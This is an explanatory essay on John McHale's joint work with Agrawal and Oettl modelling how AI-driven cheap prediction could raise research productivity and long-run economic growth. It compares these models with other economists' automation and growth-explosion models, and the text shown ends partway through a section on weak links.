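# John McHale on AI, research productivity and long-run economic growth

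## The growth problem and McHale's work on it

John McHale is Established Professor and Head of Economics at the University of Galway in Ireland. He previously taught at Harvard and at Queen's University in Ontario, and from 2011 to 2016 he was the first chair of the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which assesses the Irish government's budgets. Since 2018 he has studied how artificial intelligence (AI) might change the production of new ideas and therefore long-run economic growth.

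He works on this with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Alexander Oettl of Georgia Tech. In brief, the three argue that AI makes prediction cheap, that cheap prediction helps researchers search among far more possibilities than they could ever test, and that faster discovery can raise growth under certain conditions. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have written five main papers on the subject:

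- *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019), first a working paper in 2018: a growth model in which new ideas are combinations of existing ones and AI helps researchers find the useful combinations.
- *Superhuman Science* (2022), in a journal from 2023: a model of the discovery pipeline, from predicting which candidates will work to testing them.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), in a journal from 2024: a model of prioritized search, in which researchers rank candidates by their predicted chance of success and test them from the top down.
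- *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026): two models of AI as a tool for workers who go on doing their own tasks.
- *AI in Science* (2026): a review of what AI could do at four stages of research, on the assumption that some of them will still need human judgment.

EconPapers' *Details about John McHale* also lists a short 2025 comment on another paper, "Science in the Age of Algorithms". All five main papers are joint work, so the views in them belong to Agrawal and Oettl as much as to McHale.

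### Why growth depends on ideas

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Once a chemist has worked out how to make a drug, every factory in the world can follow the recipe at the same time, whereas only one machinist at a time can use a lathe.

The difference matters for growth because of how output depends on its inputs. McHale and his co-authors take their production function from the growth theorist Charles Jones:

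Y = (A · L)^α · K^(1−α)

Y is output, L is the labor that makes goods, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the stock of ideas, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If labor and capital both double, output doubles, but so does the number of people sharing it, so income per person stays the same. Adding capital alone helps for a while, though each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. A larger A makes every worker more productive, and all workers can use the same idea at once. In the long run, income per person in this model grows at the same rate as A.

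So the question becomes what makes A grow. Economists answer it with a knowledge production function, an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from the existing stock and the number of researchers. Paul Romer supplied the classic one in 1990:

Ȧ = ωAS

Ȧ is the flow of new ideas, S is the number of researchers, and ω (omega) is their productivity. The existing stock of ideas, A, is on the right-hand side because researchers build on what others have found. Dividing both sides by A shows that the stock grows at the rate ωS. If the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate doubles permanently.

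The record looks nothing like that. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used US Census data to show that firms' spending on research and development (R&D) has risen threefold since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed relatively flat. Romer had considered the possibility that a larger stock of ideas makes the next discovery harder, they note, and saw no evidence for it in recent history. Jones, writing in 1995, thought the flat growth rate was such evidence and changed the equation:

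Ȧ = δ · S^λ · A^φ, with φ below 1

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work, because two teams that make the same discovery add only one idea. The exponent φ measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. When λ and φ both equal 1, the equation reduces to Romer's.

Jones's steady-state growth rate, the constant rate to which the economy settles, follows in three steps. First divide by A to get the growth rate of ideas, which we can call g:

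g = δ · S^λ · A^(φ−1)

For g to be constant, the right-hand side must be constant too. Suppose researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows at rate n. Then S^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at the rate (1−φ)g, and the two must cancel:

λn = (1−φ)g

Rearranging gives the result:

g = λn / (1−φ)

If λ is 1, φ is one half and the population grows at 1 percent a year, the economy grows at 2 percent. At that rate the stock of ideas quadruples in about 70 years. This halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce, so the economy needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at 2 percent. Population growth of 1 percent supplies them, since it doubles the population in about 70 years. If the population stops growing, so does the number of researchers, and g gradually falls toward zero.

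If a government instead doubles the share of people who do research, growth jumps, then falls back to 2 percent as the larger stock of ideas makes further progress harder. With the same numbers, that stock ends up four times as large as it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, a lasting gain in income that leaves the steady-state growth rate unchanged. A one-time increase in δ also has only a level effect, because the formula for steady-state growth contains only λ, φ and n. It therefore matters a great deal where AI enters the equation.

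### Research productivity and its decline

McHale and his co-authors use "research productivity" to mean the growth rate of the stock of ideas divided by the number of researchers, which is ω in Romer's equation. If 1,000 researchers produce 2 percent growth, each accounts for 0.002 percent. If growth is still 2 percent when there are 2,000 researchers, each accounts for 0.001 percent, and research productivity has halved. ω is constant in Romer's model, but in Jones's steady state it falls every year at the rate n, because growth is steady while the number of researchers keeps rising.

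Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured ω for various industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. In their best-known case, computer chips, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so ω in that field had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level.

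Agrawal and colleagues point out in *AI in Science* that this is a demanding way to measure productivity. A researcher who adds the same number of ideas each year adds a shrinking percentage to a growing stock, and so counts as less productive each year. The alternative is to count new ideas per researcher, Ȧ/S, which equals ωA. If ω halves while the stock quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many new ideas as before. The three economists think something like this happened in semiconductors, but they keep the stricter measure for consistency with the literature.

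Recent work has reopened the question of what the decline means. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) supports the view that ideas are getting harder to find. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew by about 3.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2007 and by almost nothing from 2010 to 2022, while R&D spending relative to the size of firms and industries broadly rose over the period. The slowdown affected large and smaller firms in both fast-growing and slow-growing industries, as one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find everywhere. The paper's estimates of how much productivity rises with R&D are also consistently larger for the years to 2006 than for the whole period to 2022.

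Fort and colleagues asked whether R&D still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They followed American firms from 1977 to 2021, using patents as a measure of ideas. Patents per dollar of R&D rose. A 1 percent increase in a firm's R&D spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but growth that patents did not account for fell, especially after 2002. The researchers suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and they list regulation and market structure among other possible causes.

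This disagreement is partly about definitions. Patents per dollar is a version of Ȧ/S, and in Jones's equation that ratio can rise while ω falls, provided φ lies between 0 and 1 and duplication is not too severe. The disagreement is also partly about which firms to count. Manufacturers' share of patenting fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third by the 2010s, and patents per dollar did decline among companies listed on the stock market, so a study of listed manufacturers will tend to give a more pessimistic result. But Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census data on manufacturing alone from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to R&D had risen sharply. They conclude that innovations now go out of date sooner as rivals overtake them, which would explain how firms could invent more while overall productivity stagnated.

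It therefore seems well established that ω, measured with output growth, fell in the decades before AI tools spread through research. The cause of the fall is much less certain, and it matters for McHale's argument. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, explains why. If Bloom and his co-authors are right, the main constraint on growth is a shortage of research effort, and a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If the obstacle is instead in putting ideas to use, more ideas will help less than the equations imply.

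### Why ideas might get harder to find

McHale and his co-authors agree with Bloom on the facts, and *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Agrawal and colleagues, draws on two main explanations for them. One is that people find the easy ideas first. Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon have both made this case for the American economy. By Gordon's figures, its total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) grew by 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.40 percent a year between 2004 and 2014.

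Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed the other explanation in 2009, calling it the "burden of knowledge". As the stock of knowledge grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it. He pointed to scientists finishing their doctorates later and working in larger teams, because no single person knows enough to make the next advance. Both trends fit the explanation, though cheaper communication could also have enlarged teams.

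McHale and his co-authors model the burden by assuming that a researcher has access to A^φ of the world's A ideas, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is again one half, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas when the world has 100, or 10 percent of them. When the world has 10,000, the researcher can draw on 100, or only 1 percent. Under their assumptions, this φ is also the exponent in Charles Jones's equation, so a technology that gives researchers better access to existing knowledge would raise the steady-state growth rate itself.

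Access also depends on whom a researcher knows and where they work. Long before either wrote about AI, McHale and Agrawal published papers together on how knowledge passes between inventors through former colleagues and social ties.

In their 2023 paper, the three add a reason that concerns the subject matter of modern research. Advances in physics during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave inventors theories they could use to predict what was likely to work. Many of today's hardest problems are in biology, such as designing a protein or finding a small molecule that will bind to one, and researchers lack good predictions there because they have no comparable theory.

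### AI as cheap prediction

Economists often describe a new technology by what it makes cheaper. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and people then used it for tasks nobody had thought of as arithmetic before, such as editing photographs. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. McHale's work with Agrawal and Oettl uses both the idea and the phrase.

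In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation*, a set of slides, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) define prediction as using information you have to generate information you don't have, which need not be about the future. A doctor who infers a disease from a scan is predicting in this sense, and so is a chemist who guesses which untested molecule will bind to a protein. The definition also covers systems that generate text or molecules. Agrawal and colleagues count a program as predicting when it proposes a new molecule by drawing from the range of molecules likely to have the right properties.

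When the price of something falls, people buy more of it and use it in place of more expensive alternatives. A laboratory that once relied on a chemist's intuition to choose which compounds to make can now use a model to score millions of them. Demand also tends to rise for whatever people use alongside the cheaper good, which for prediction means data to train the models and people who can decide what is worth predicting. The effect on laboratory testing is less clear. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal and colleagues show that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation.

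Research is a promising place for all this because researchers rarely know beforehand which attempt will succeed. *Superhuman Science* opens with the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 AlphaFold won an international competition that Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, helped assess. Lupas's laboratory had been trying for ten years to work out the structure of one protein, and with AlphaFold's help he had it in half an hour.

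## How better prediction could speed up discovery and growth

AlphaFold saved one laboratory years of work on one protein. Whether such savings add up to faster economic growth depends on how researchers turn old ideas into new ones, a step that Romer's and Jones's equations don't explain. Agrawal and colleagues tried to explain it in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*. They started from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth, in which new ideas are combinations of existing ones.

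### Counting combinations

A researcher in the model has access to A^φ of the world's A ideas. Each of those ideas can be in a combination or out of it, so two ideas allow four combinations, three allow eight, and A^φ ideas allow 2^(A^φ). If A is 100 and φ is 0.5, the researcher has access to 10 ideas, which allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 ideas would allow more than a million. The count includes single ideas and the empty combination, which keeps the algebra simple.

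Most combinations are useless, and researchers already know many of the useful ones. The three economists therefore assume that each researcher's discoveries in a given period are proportional to

[(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

The exponent θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures search power, meaning how well researchers can turn a larger set of possibilities into discoveries. When the set is large, 1 percent more combinations yields about θ percent more discoveries. As θ falls toward zero, the expression approaches

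ln(2) · A^φ

where ln(2) is about 0.69. Discoveries then grow only in line with the number of ideas within reach, even though the number of combinations is exploding. One way to picture this is a chemist who starts from a recipe that works and changes one ingredient at a time. With 10 ideas the chemist has 10 such changes to try, out of 1,024 possible recipes. Multiplying by S^λ, the number of researchers adjusted for duplicated work, gives Jones's equation, which is therefore the special case of this model in which search power is zero.

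With 10 ideas within reach, the expression equals 6.9 when θ is 0, 10 when θ is 0.1 and 15 when θ is 0.2. The gaps widen quickly as knowledge grows. The table shows research productivity, which is each researcher's new ideas as a percentage of the existing stock, with φ set to 0.5 and the constant of proportionality set to 1.

| Stock of ideas | Ideas within reach | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
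| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 15 |
| 400 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 19 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 80 |

When θ is 0, research productivity halves each time the stock quadruples, as in Jones's model. When θ is 0.1, it falls at first and then recovers. When θ is 0.2, it is higher at each step.

Search power also determines whether teamwork helps. With θ at 0.2, two researchers who each know 10 ideas, with none in common, make 30 discoveries in total if they work apart and 75 if they pool their ideas. With θ at 0, they make about 14 in total either way.

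### Three places where AI could enter

AI could raise φ by improving access to knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues have in mind search tools such as Google, or BenchSci, which searches published papers for compounds that work in experiments. If the population grows at 1 percent a year and λ is 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently lifts steady-state growth, λn/(1−φ), from 2 to 2.5 percent.

Raising φ is difficult because it is an exponent, so a tool must multiply a researcher's reach by more as the stock of ideas grows. When the world has 100 ideas, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lets a researcher reach about 16 of them instead of 10, a 1.6-fold increase. When it has a million, the same change means reaching about 4,000 instead of 1,000, a fourfold increase. A tool that always doubled a researcher's reach would only double the flow of discoveries from any given stock, which in the long run is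 a level effect and doesn't raise the growth rate. The paper does not estimate how much real search tools raise φ.

AI could also raise the constant of proportionality, so that researchers make more discoveries from any given set of combinations. As in Jones's equation, this has only a level effect, though it can be a large one. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, doubling the constant raises the long-run stock of ideas as much as doubling the number of researchers.

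The three economists are most interested in an increase in θ, or search power. As examples, they give Atomwise, whose software predicts which molecules might make good drugs, and Deep Genomics, whose software predicts what a change in DNA will do inside a cell. Greater search power speeds up growth, especially when researchers also have good access to knowledge. However, one of the model's assumptions makes this acceleration temporary.

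### The assumption that rules out a singularity

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ shrinks toward zero as the stock of ideas grows. A larger stock means a larger and more complex space to search, and they suppose that this complexity will eventually overwhelm any AI. Growth then returns to the rate in Jones's formula.

Without that assumption, if θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually rise without limit. With θ fixed at 0.01 and φ at 0.5, for example, research productivity would fall until the world had about 53,000 ideas and then rise ever faster. The paper describes this as a separate route to a singularity. William Nordhaus had studied a route in which the products of fast-improving computing replace other goods throughout the economy, and thought it highly unlikely. The route in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* runs through research itself, so it does not depend on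 that replacement.

The assumption also has to be stronger than the paper's condition that θ approaches zero, because the number of combinations is growing at the same time. With φ at 0.5, θ must at least halve, in the long run, each time the stock of ideas quadruples. If it exactly halves, starting from 0.1 at a stock of 100, each researcher makes 10 discoveries, then 20, then 40, always 44 percent more than with no search power, so the gain is a level effect. If θ falls faster, the advantage fades. If θ falls by only a quarter with each quadrupling, it still approaches zero, but growth eventually explodes.

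The paper gives no evidence of how fast θ falls, or that it falls at all. The economists say they prefer Jones's formula as the long-run case because unbounded growth would break any reasonable model and any actual economy. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth in models of this kind and say they rule it out as a discipline on themselves. The 2019 model therefore can't be used to judge how likely a singularity is, since the answer follows from what one assumes about θ. It does show that the thing to watch is whether AI's ability to find useful combinations keeps up as the number of combinations grows.

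### Testing the best candidates first

By 2023 Agrawal and his two colleagues had come to think that a model of combining ideas from anywhere would suit an AI with human-like general intelligence better than the tools then in use. Those tools searched a fixed set of designs, such as all the molecules that chemists could build from certain parts. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* therefore models a narrower task that they call prioritized search.

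A company wants a molecule that will bind to a particular protein. A predictive model, which could be an AI or a chemist's intuition, gives every candidate a probability of success. The company ranks the candidates, tests the most promising one, and works its way down the list. It stops when a test succeeds, or when the next candidate's chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test. If a successful drug is worth $100 million and a test costs $3 million, the company will not test anything with less than a 3 percent chance. The probability that the whole search succeeds is

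1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z)

where q₁ is the top candidate's chance of success and z is the number of candidates worth testing.

Suppose the top five candidates have chances of 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 percent. The company will test at most three, run 2.8 tests on average, and have an 18 percent chance of finding a drug. Now suppose a better model puts the top five at 40, 5, 2, 1 and 1 percent. The company will test at most two, run 1.6 tests on average, and have a 43 percent chance of finding a drug. The better model helps by raising the odds at the top of the list and by ruling out candidates further down.

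*AI in Science* has a simpler version in which an AI proposes designs that each have the same chance of success, γ. The expected number of tests needed to find one that works is then 1/γ. Raising γ from 1 to 5 percent cuts that number from 100 to 20, but going from 5 to 10 percent saves only 10 more tests. Once predictions are good, further progress depends more on how long each test takes.

### Whether laboratories will need more tests or fewer

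A company that needs fewer tests for each discovery may still run more tests in total. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal and colleagues show that whether it does depends on what the company is looking for and how it runs its tests.

If every success has its own value, as when several versions of a drug suit different patients, better prediction increases testing. More candidates now have a high enough chance of success to justify the cost. (This holds as long as testing candidates at random would lose money.)

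If the company needs only one success and must choose a whole batch of candidates in advance, better prediction can lead it to test more candidates or fewer. An extra candidate is useful only if it works and all the others fail. When tests are cheap, the company already tests many candidates in case most of them fail, and better prediction lets it test fewer. When tests are expensive, it tests very few, and better prediction makes a few more worth testing.

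If the company needs one success and can test candidates one at a time, better prediction will probably reduce the average number of tests, because success tends to come sooner. But the number could rise, since the company may be willing to test more candidates before giving up.

Better prediction can also favor riskier projects. Suppose each test costs $1 million. One candidate has a 10 percent chance of earning $20 million, and another has a 2 percent chance of earning $60 million. The paper's rule divides the cost of a test by the chance of success and subtracts the result from the prize, so both candidates score 10 and tie for first place. If a better model raises the first candidate's chance to 11 percent and the second's to 2.5 percent, their scores become 10.9 and 20, and the second moves ahead even though its chance rose by fewer percentage points.

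### Why testing capacity matters

Most discoveries have to pass several stages after the prediction, and weak later stages can waste much of the gain from better prediction. Suppose a laboratory screen costs 1 percent of the value of a success and the final trial costs 20 percent. If the screen never makes mistakes, *Superhuman Science* implies that a candidate is worth screening if its chance of success is at least 1.25 percent. If the screen rejects a fifth of good candidates and passes a fifth of bad ones, the threshold rises to 7.4 percent. However accurate the AI that found it, a company would then drop a candidate with a 5 percent chance before any laboratory work.

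These bottlenecks matter most when better prediction would otherwise send more candidates forward, and less when it narrows the search, because fewer candidates then have to pass through the expensive stages.

The speed of testing also matters. When a test takes years, as a clinical trial can, a company can't wait for each result before starting the next test, so it has to test many candidates at once and loses the chance to stop after the first success. With fast tests, it can try one candidate at a time and learn from each result. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better prediction makes it more profitable to invest in testing, and that more testing capacity makes it more profitable to improve prediction. They also warn that companies may stay stuck with slow tests in large batches, because switching means reorganizing the whole process. They see a possible case for public funding here,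 and note that in 2023 Canada made one of its largest federal research grants to "self-driving" laboratories, where an AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

AlphaFold offers a test of these ideas. Working out a protein's structure in the laboratory used to take months or even years, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, apparently using the predictions to help. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. But early-stage drug development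 has not yet shifted toward the newly covered proteins.

This fits the argument that prediction and testing work together. It also shows that a gain at one stage can still be far from a finished product. The 15 to 40 percent is a relative figure, so it could partly reflect researchers switching from one set of proteins to another, in which case total research rose by less.

### The four-stage formula

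*AI in Science* brings these pieces together in a single formula for research productivity:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

Each letter stands for a stage of research. In the drug example, α is the chance that, in a given period, a team comes up with a good question, such as which molecule could repair a faulty protein. β measures how well the team finds an idea for answering it, such as a family of molecules that might work. γ is the chance that a proposed design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can run in a period. (This δ differs from the constant in Jones's equation.) If AI raises γ from 1 to 5 percent and nothing else changes, ω rises fivefold.

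Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team expects to have enough scientists to run every necessary test even if it found a question and an idea in every period, which leaves it with some spare capacity. A higher γ means fewer tests, so a smaller team can make the same discoveries, but the economy grows faster only if the people it no longer needs work on other questions. The formula also multiplies the stages together, which is optimistic because a fivefold gain at one stage becomes a fivefold gain overall, however slow the other stages are. Agrawal and colleagues stress bottlenecks throughout the chapter, but their formula has no ceiling like the one in models with weak links.

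### A different claim about growth

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, told an audience in New York that whether AI is a transformative investment or a speculative bubble depends on where it enters the production function. The team's 2019 model, for example, ends in Jones's equation, where only better access to knowledge raises growth permanently. The 2026 formula belongs to Romer's equation, Ȧ = ωAS, where any lasting rise in ω raises growth permanently. If AI doubles ω and the number of researchers stays the same, growth rises from 2 to 4 percent and stays there.

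The difference comes from how much a research team can know. In the 2019 model, each researcher has access to A^φ ideas, a shrinking share of the total. In the 2026 chapter, a team has access to all A ideas, which in effect sets φ equal to 1 and removes the burden of knowledge from the model. The economists again let search power fall to zero, which makes the chance of finding a new idea proportional to A, as in Romer's equation. They acknowledge that they chose strong assumptions to get this result.

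For several decades the two versions would be hard to tell apart. Suppose AI doubles the constant in Jones's equation, with φ at 0.5, λ at 1 and the number of researchers growing at 1 percent a year. Growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent and then falls gradually back toward 2 percent, but it is still 2.9 percent after 50 years and 2.5 percent after 100.

The record of falling research productivity favors the 2019 version. Romer's equation gives steady growth only if ω stays constant, and Bloom and his co-authors found it falling in one field after another. If the causes of that decline persist, they will gradually offset any one-time gain from AI, and growth will drift back down much as it does in Jones's model. To keep growth at 4 percent, AI would have to keep improving research for as long as the decline continued.

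Agrawal and colleagues would regard even an increase in long-run growth from 2 to 4 percent as transformational, because countries have found it so hard to raise growth by small amounts. Over 70 years, income per person would grow almost sixteenfold instead of fourfold. In the 2019 model, with the population growing at 1 percent, φ would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.75 for growth to reach 4 percent. In a world with 10,000 ideas, each researcher would need access to 1,000 of them instead of 100.

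## How other economists model AI and growth

In McHale's models, people do the research and AI improves their odds of success. Most other growth economists start with automation, in which AI performs a task in place of a person. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter from the same 2019 book as *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. Benjamin Jones proposed the burden of knowledge, and McHale uses Charles Jones's growth equation.

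### Automation and the cost disease

In their model, the economy combines many tasks, some of which machines can do in place of people. The tasks are weak links, meaning they complement one another so strongly that the slowest to improve limit total output.

The idea goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. If machines make food ten times cheaper, people don't eat ten times as much, so they spend less on food and more on things like nursing, which has not become cheaper. The economy's growth then depends more on nursing. Economists call this the cost disease.

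Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, until they do almost everything. Output settles into steady growth, and the owners of machines still receive only about a third of all income. Workers receive the rest, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. (The result can fail if automation is very fast relative to investment in machines.)

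The three economists then applied the model to research. If machines take over some research tasks and automation stops there, people still have to do the remaining ones, and with φ below 1 the gain is a level effect. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of what remains, growth rises permanently. With λ at 1, the steady-state growth rate becomes

g = (c + n) / (1 − φ)

where c is the rate at which automation makes human researchers more effective. A thousand researchers spread over 100 tasks amount to 10 per task. Once machines do half the tasks there are 20 per task, although nobody has hired anyone. With φ at 0.5 and both n and c at 1 percent, the economy grows at 4 percent instead of 2.

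This permanent rise requires AI to keep taking over tasks indefinitely, but it does not require the better access to knowledge that McHale's 2019 model depends on.

### When automation makes growth explode

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of singularity. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion output becomes infinite by a particular date.

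If machines do every task in producing goods, output equals A times the stock of machines. Machines can then build more machines without a shortage of workers limiting growth, and each improvement in A makes the stock grow faster. Steady progress in A therefore produces a Type I explosion.

If machines do every task in research, the explosion can be Type II. New ideas raise output, some of that output goes into building more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. If λ is 1, any φ above zero is enough for a Type II explosion.

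Partial automation can also be enough if tasks are easier to substitute for one another than weak links are. Suppose machines account for a share *a* of goods production and a share *b* of research. In the simplest version of the model, growth explodes if

b > (1 − a)(1 − φ)

When *a*, *b* and φ are all one half, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25, so growth explodes even though people still do half the work. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, later found a mistake in the original argument and supplied a correct proof, so the result still holds.

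Aghion and colleagues also explain what could prevent this. Some essential task may resist automation. Ideas may get harder to find for machines as well as for people. An AI might escape the burden of knowledge, since it could absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can, but if the easy ideas are gone, it would not change which ideas are left to find. Physical limits could also hold back growth. Computers have become more than 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and economic growth has not accelerated. Very fast progress could also remove the incentive to innovate, because rivals would overtake each invention before its owner had earned anything from it.

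Running out of ideas is a problem for McHale's argument, because the 2019 model could include it only by assuming that search power falls toward zero.

### Automating research, production or both

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the competing models in a common framework in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They sort the models by whether AI enters goods production, research or both, and by how easily it can replace people there. They revised the review in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

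If machines only complement workers in goods production, the supply of labor still limits growth. If machines can replace workers, growth accelerates dramatically, even if research is not automated. Scarce land and natural resources would slow this growth, but they account for less than 5 percent of income, and even with a share of 5 percent, automating production would raise the steady-state growth rate more than tenfold.

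The effect of automating research alone is less certain. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, because a more productive economy can afford more computers. Putting A in place of S in Jones's equation gives

g = δ · A^λ · A^(φ−1) = δ · A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ exceeds 1, growth accelerates. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, for example, the growth rate doubles each time A quadruples. If λ + φ is below 1, growth fades. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.25, the growth rate halves each time A rises sixteenfold.

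The condition for acceleration is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) exceeding 1. Trammell and Korinek's main estimate of that ratio, taken from Bloom and his co-authors, is about one third. On this estimate, automated research would speed up growth for a time, but the long-run rate would still depend on population. With the population growing at 1 percent a year, it would rise only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

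The temporary boom could still be large. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months.

The ratio might also be higher for AI, because a company could run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers seems to have fallen as more people have gone into research. The ratio is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software efficiency, assuming neither field's progress depended on help from other fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, extend the condition to a case in which better chips and better software both add to the number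 of virtual researchers. But useful research may depend on information that comes only from real economic activity, so a huge number of AI researchers could run short of things to learn from.

In their 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek put McHale's model in a separate category, AI assistance in research. They show that a permanent increase in search power, McHale's θ, produces a Type II explosion, and they infer that θ is presumably zero today. Growth would explode even if the number of human researchers stayed at 1,000 forever. With weak links, the kind of explosion Aghion and colleagues describe requires machines that can do every research task, but the machines need not be better than people at finding useful combinations.

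The 2023 version also notes a difficulty for McHale. The model needs φ to be above zero, but the figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply a φ of about −2 if λ is 1. With a negative φ, researchers would have access to fewer ideas, and so fewer combinations, as the world's stock of ideas grew.

McHale's model can still fit this estimate, because the data determine only the ratio of λ to 1−φ. The ratio is also one third if λ and φ are both 0.25. But if φ is positive, λ must be below one third, so doubling the number of researchers would increase the flow of ideas by less than 26 percent. The model therefore fits the estimate only if adding researchers mostly duplicates work.

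The revised review also uses the model to compare AI systems with human researchers. If ideas are getting harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations, large AI systems might face a higher φ than people do, which would make automated research more likely to accelerate growth.

### Acemoglu's ten-year limit

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology focuses on the production of goods and services over a decade. Agrawal and colleagues quote his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 percent and GDP by at most 0.90 percent over that period. For GDP, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

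This method makes large estimates hard to reach. To a first approximation, a new technology raises productivity by the share of spending it affects multiplied by the saving on that spending. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses the same approach. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of labor tasks, performs 40 percent of the work in them, and cuts the cost of that work by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labor earns 60 percent of income, so productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, which is more than Acemoglu estimates.

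Acemoglu leaves out changes to science because he considers large ones unlikely within ten years. McHale and his co-authors think AI is already changing how science works, so their disagreement with him begins with which effects to count, before any arithmetic.

Including research may not change ten-year projections much, though. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP in their model, so it also rises by 32 percent. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the gain takes decades.

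In this model, AI helps research by making the economy more productive, so the research budget buys more. It does not help researchers choose what to test, which is the effect McHale cares about most. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the innovation effect is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

AI can also raise GDP through spending, before it makes anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. Investment in data centers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three-quarters of it was spent on imports. These figures are close to Acemoglu's limits but can't be used to test them, because Furman measured extra demand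 and left out productivity gains.

Evidence on productivity is still thin. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. Furman was somewhat more optimistic in an interview for Feng's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He thought AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, and he expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent. An extra percentage point a year would raise output by about 10 percent over a decade, more than ten times Acemoglu's limit.

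### How weak links limit the gains

Agrawal and colleagues contrast Acemoglu with Charles Jones, who in 2024 considered a scenario in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. Jones assumed this growth rate, rather than predicting it, to ask how much danger from AI people should accept in return. His later work is more cautious. In 2026 he and Christopher Tonetti calibrated a growth model with weak links, in which growth eventually accelerates but output is only 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 percent after 40.

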